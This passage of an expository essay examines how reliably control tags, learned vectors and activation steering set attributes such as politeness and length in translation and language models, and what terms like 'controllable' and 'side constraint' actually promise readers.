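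Methods that alter a model's internal activity have a similar trade-off. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally expressed the requested concept more clearly but did more damage to other qualities, such as fluency and relevance. None of the methods that alter internal activity expressed the concept better than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

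### Tags as a contract with the user

Schioppa, Sokolov and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions*, argue that control inputs make a translation system more trustworthy. A translator often can't tell from the source which style the user wants. Letting the user choose, they argue, provides an explicit contract: "whenever there is an ambiguity, we enable users' agency".

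Read literally, this offers a choice but does not guarantee a result. On that reading, the translation of "You foolish boy", where the English leaves little doubt about the form of address, would also be acceptable. But how often the system produces the requested result still matters, because that result is what a user who sets a tag wants.

They trained English-to-German systems with tags for length, word order and politeness, then translated 949 film subtitles with each politeness setting and checked the output with Sennrich and colleagues' rules. Without a tag, 62.7% of the translations were polite and 8.5% were informal. With the polite tag, between 85% and 88% were polite, depending on the order of the three tags. With the informal tag, between 78% and 83% were informal. The informal tag had a large effect, considering that only 1.2% of the training sentences were informal, but it did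 not guarantee an informal translation, since it failed about one time in five.

The tags also came with conditions that a user would be unlikely to know about:

- **Order.** Rearranging the same three tags changed the BLEU score on news from 26.6 to 27.3.
- **Type of text.** The length tags had a different effect on subtitles than on news.
- **Direction.** Moving the length tag up a step didn't always make the translation longer.
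- **Meaning.** A third politeness setting, for sentences that the rules couldn't classify, often replaced "you" with the impersonal *man*. "What would you like to eat?" became *Was will man essen?*, roughly "What would one like to eat?"

Schioppa and colleagues propose replacing tags with learned vectors, which the user can make stronger or weaker. The vectors controlled length much more consistently than tags across news and subtitles. At the original settings, they controlled politeness less reliably than tags: the output was polite 78% of the time when politeness was requested, and informal 70% of the time when informality was requested. Turning up the informal setting raised the latter figure to about 80%.

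A contract normally also states what happens if one side fails to deliver. When a tag fails, the system doesn't report it, and the user may not know enough German to notice. A system that checks each translation and returns nothing when the check fails is closer to a contract, because the user at least learns of the failures that the checker catches.

### What "controllable" tells a reader

Other words in this literature make different claims:

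| Word | What it describes | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | The model receives the input | The output may depend on it |
| Steering | Someone pushes the output in a chosen direction | The push has some effect, perhaps on other attributes too |
| Control | Someone sets an attribute | The setting works at some rate, over some range of inputs |
| Constraint | A rule limits the output | No finished output breaks the rule, if the decoder enforces it |

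"Conditioning" is the safest description of what a control token does, but it is so broad that it also covers a token the network ignores. "Side constraint", Sennrich and colleagues' term, is the most misleading, because the token doesn't rule out any output.

A paper with "controllable" in its title usually gives evidence that outputs comply more often with the input than without it, which is the weakest of the four claims about control. The word doesn't imply a particular success rate, or even success in both directions. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports that prompts asking for formal text scored 99.2 out of 100, averaged over nine models, while prompts asking for informal text scored 41.5. The score is a harmonic mean of several measures, not a match rate. Testing only formal requests would have made control over formality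 look nearly perfect, even though the models may just have been writing in their usual style.

Readers of a product description will naturally take "controllable tone" to mean that they choose the tone and the product delivers it, and unlike readers of a paper, they often can't look up the results. Citing an official standard may not help either. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers observing a system's state, moving it from one state to another and transferring control of it. A translation system could do well on all three and still address a customer as *du*, the informal German "you", when the user had chosen a formal tone.
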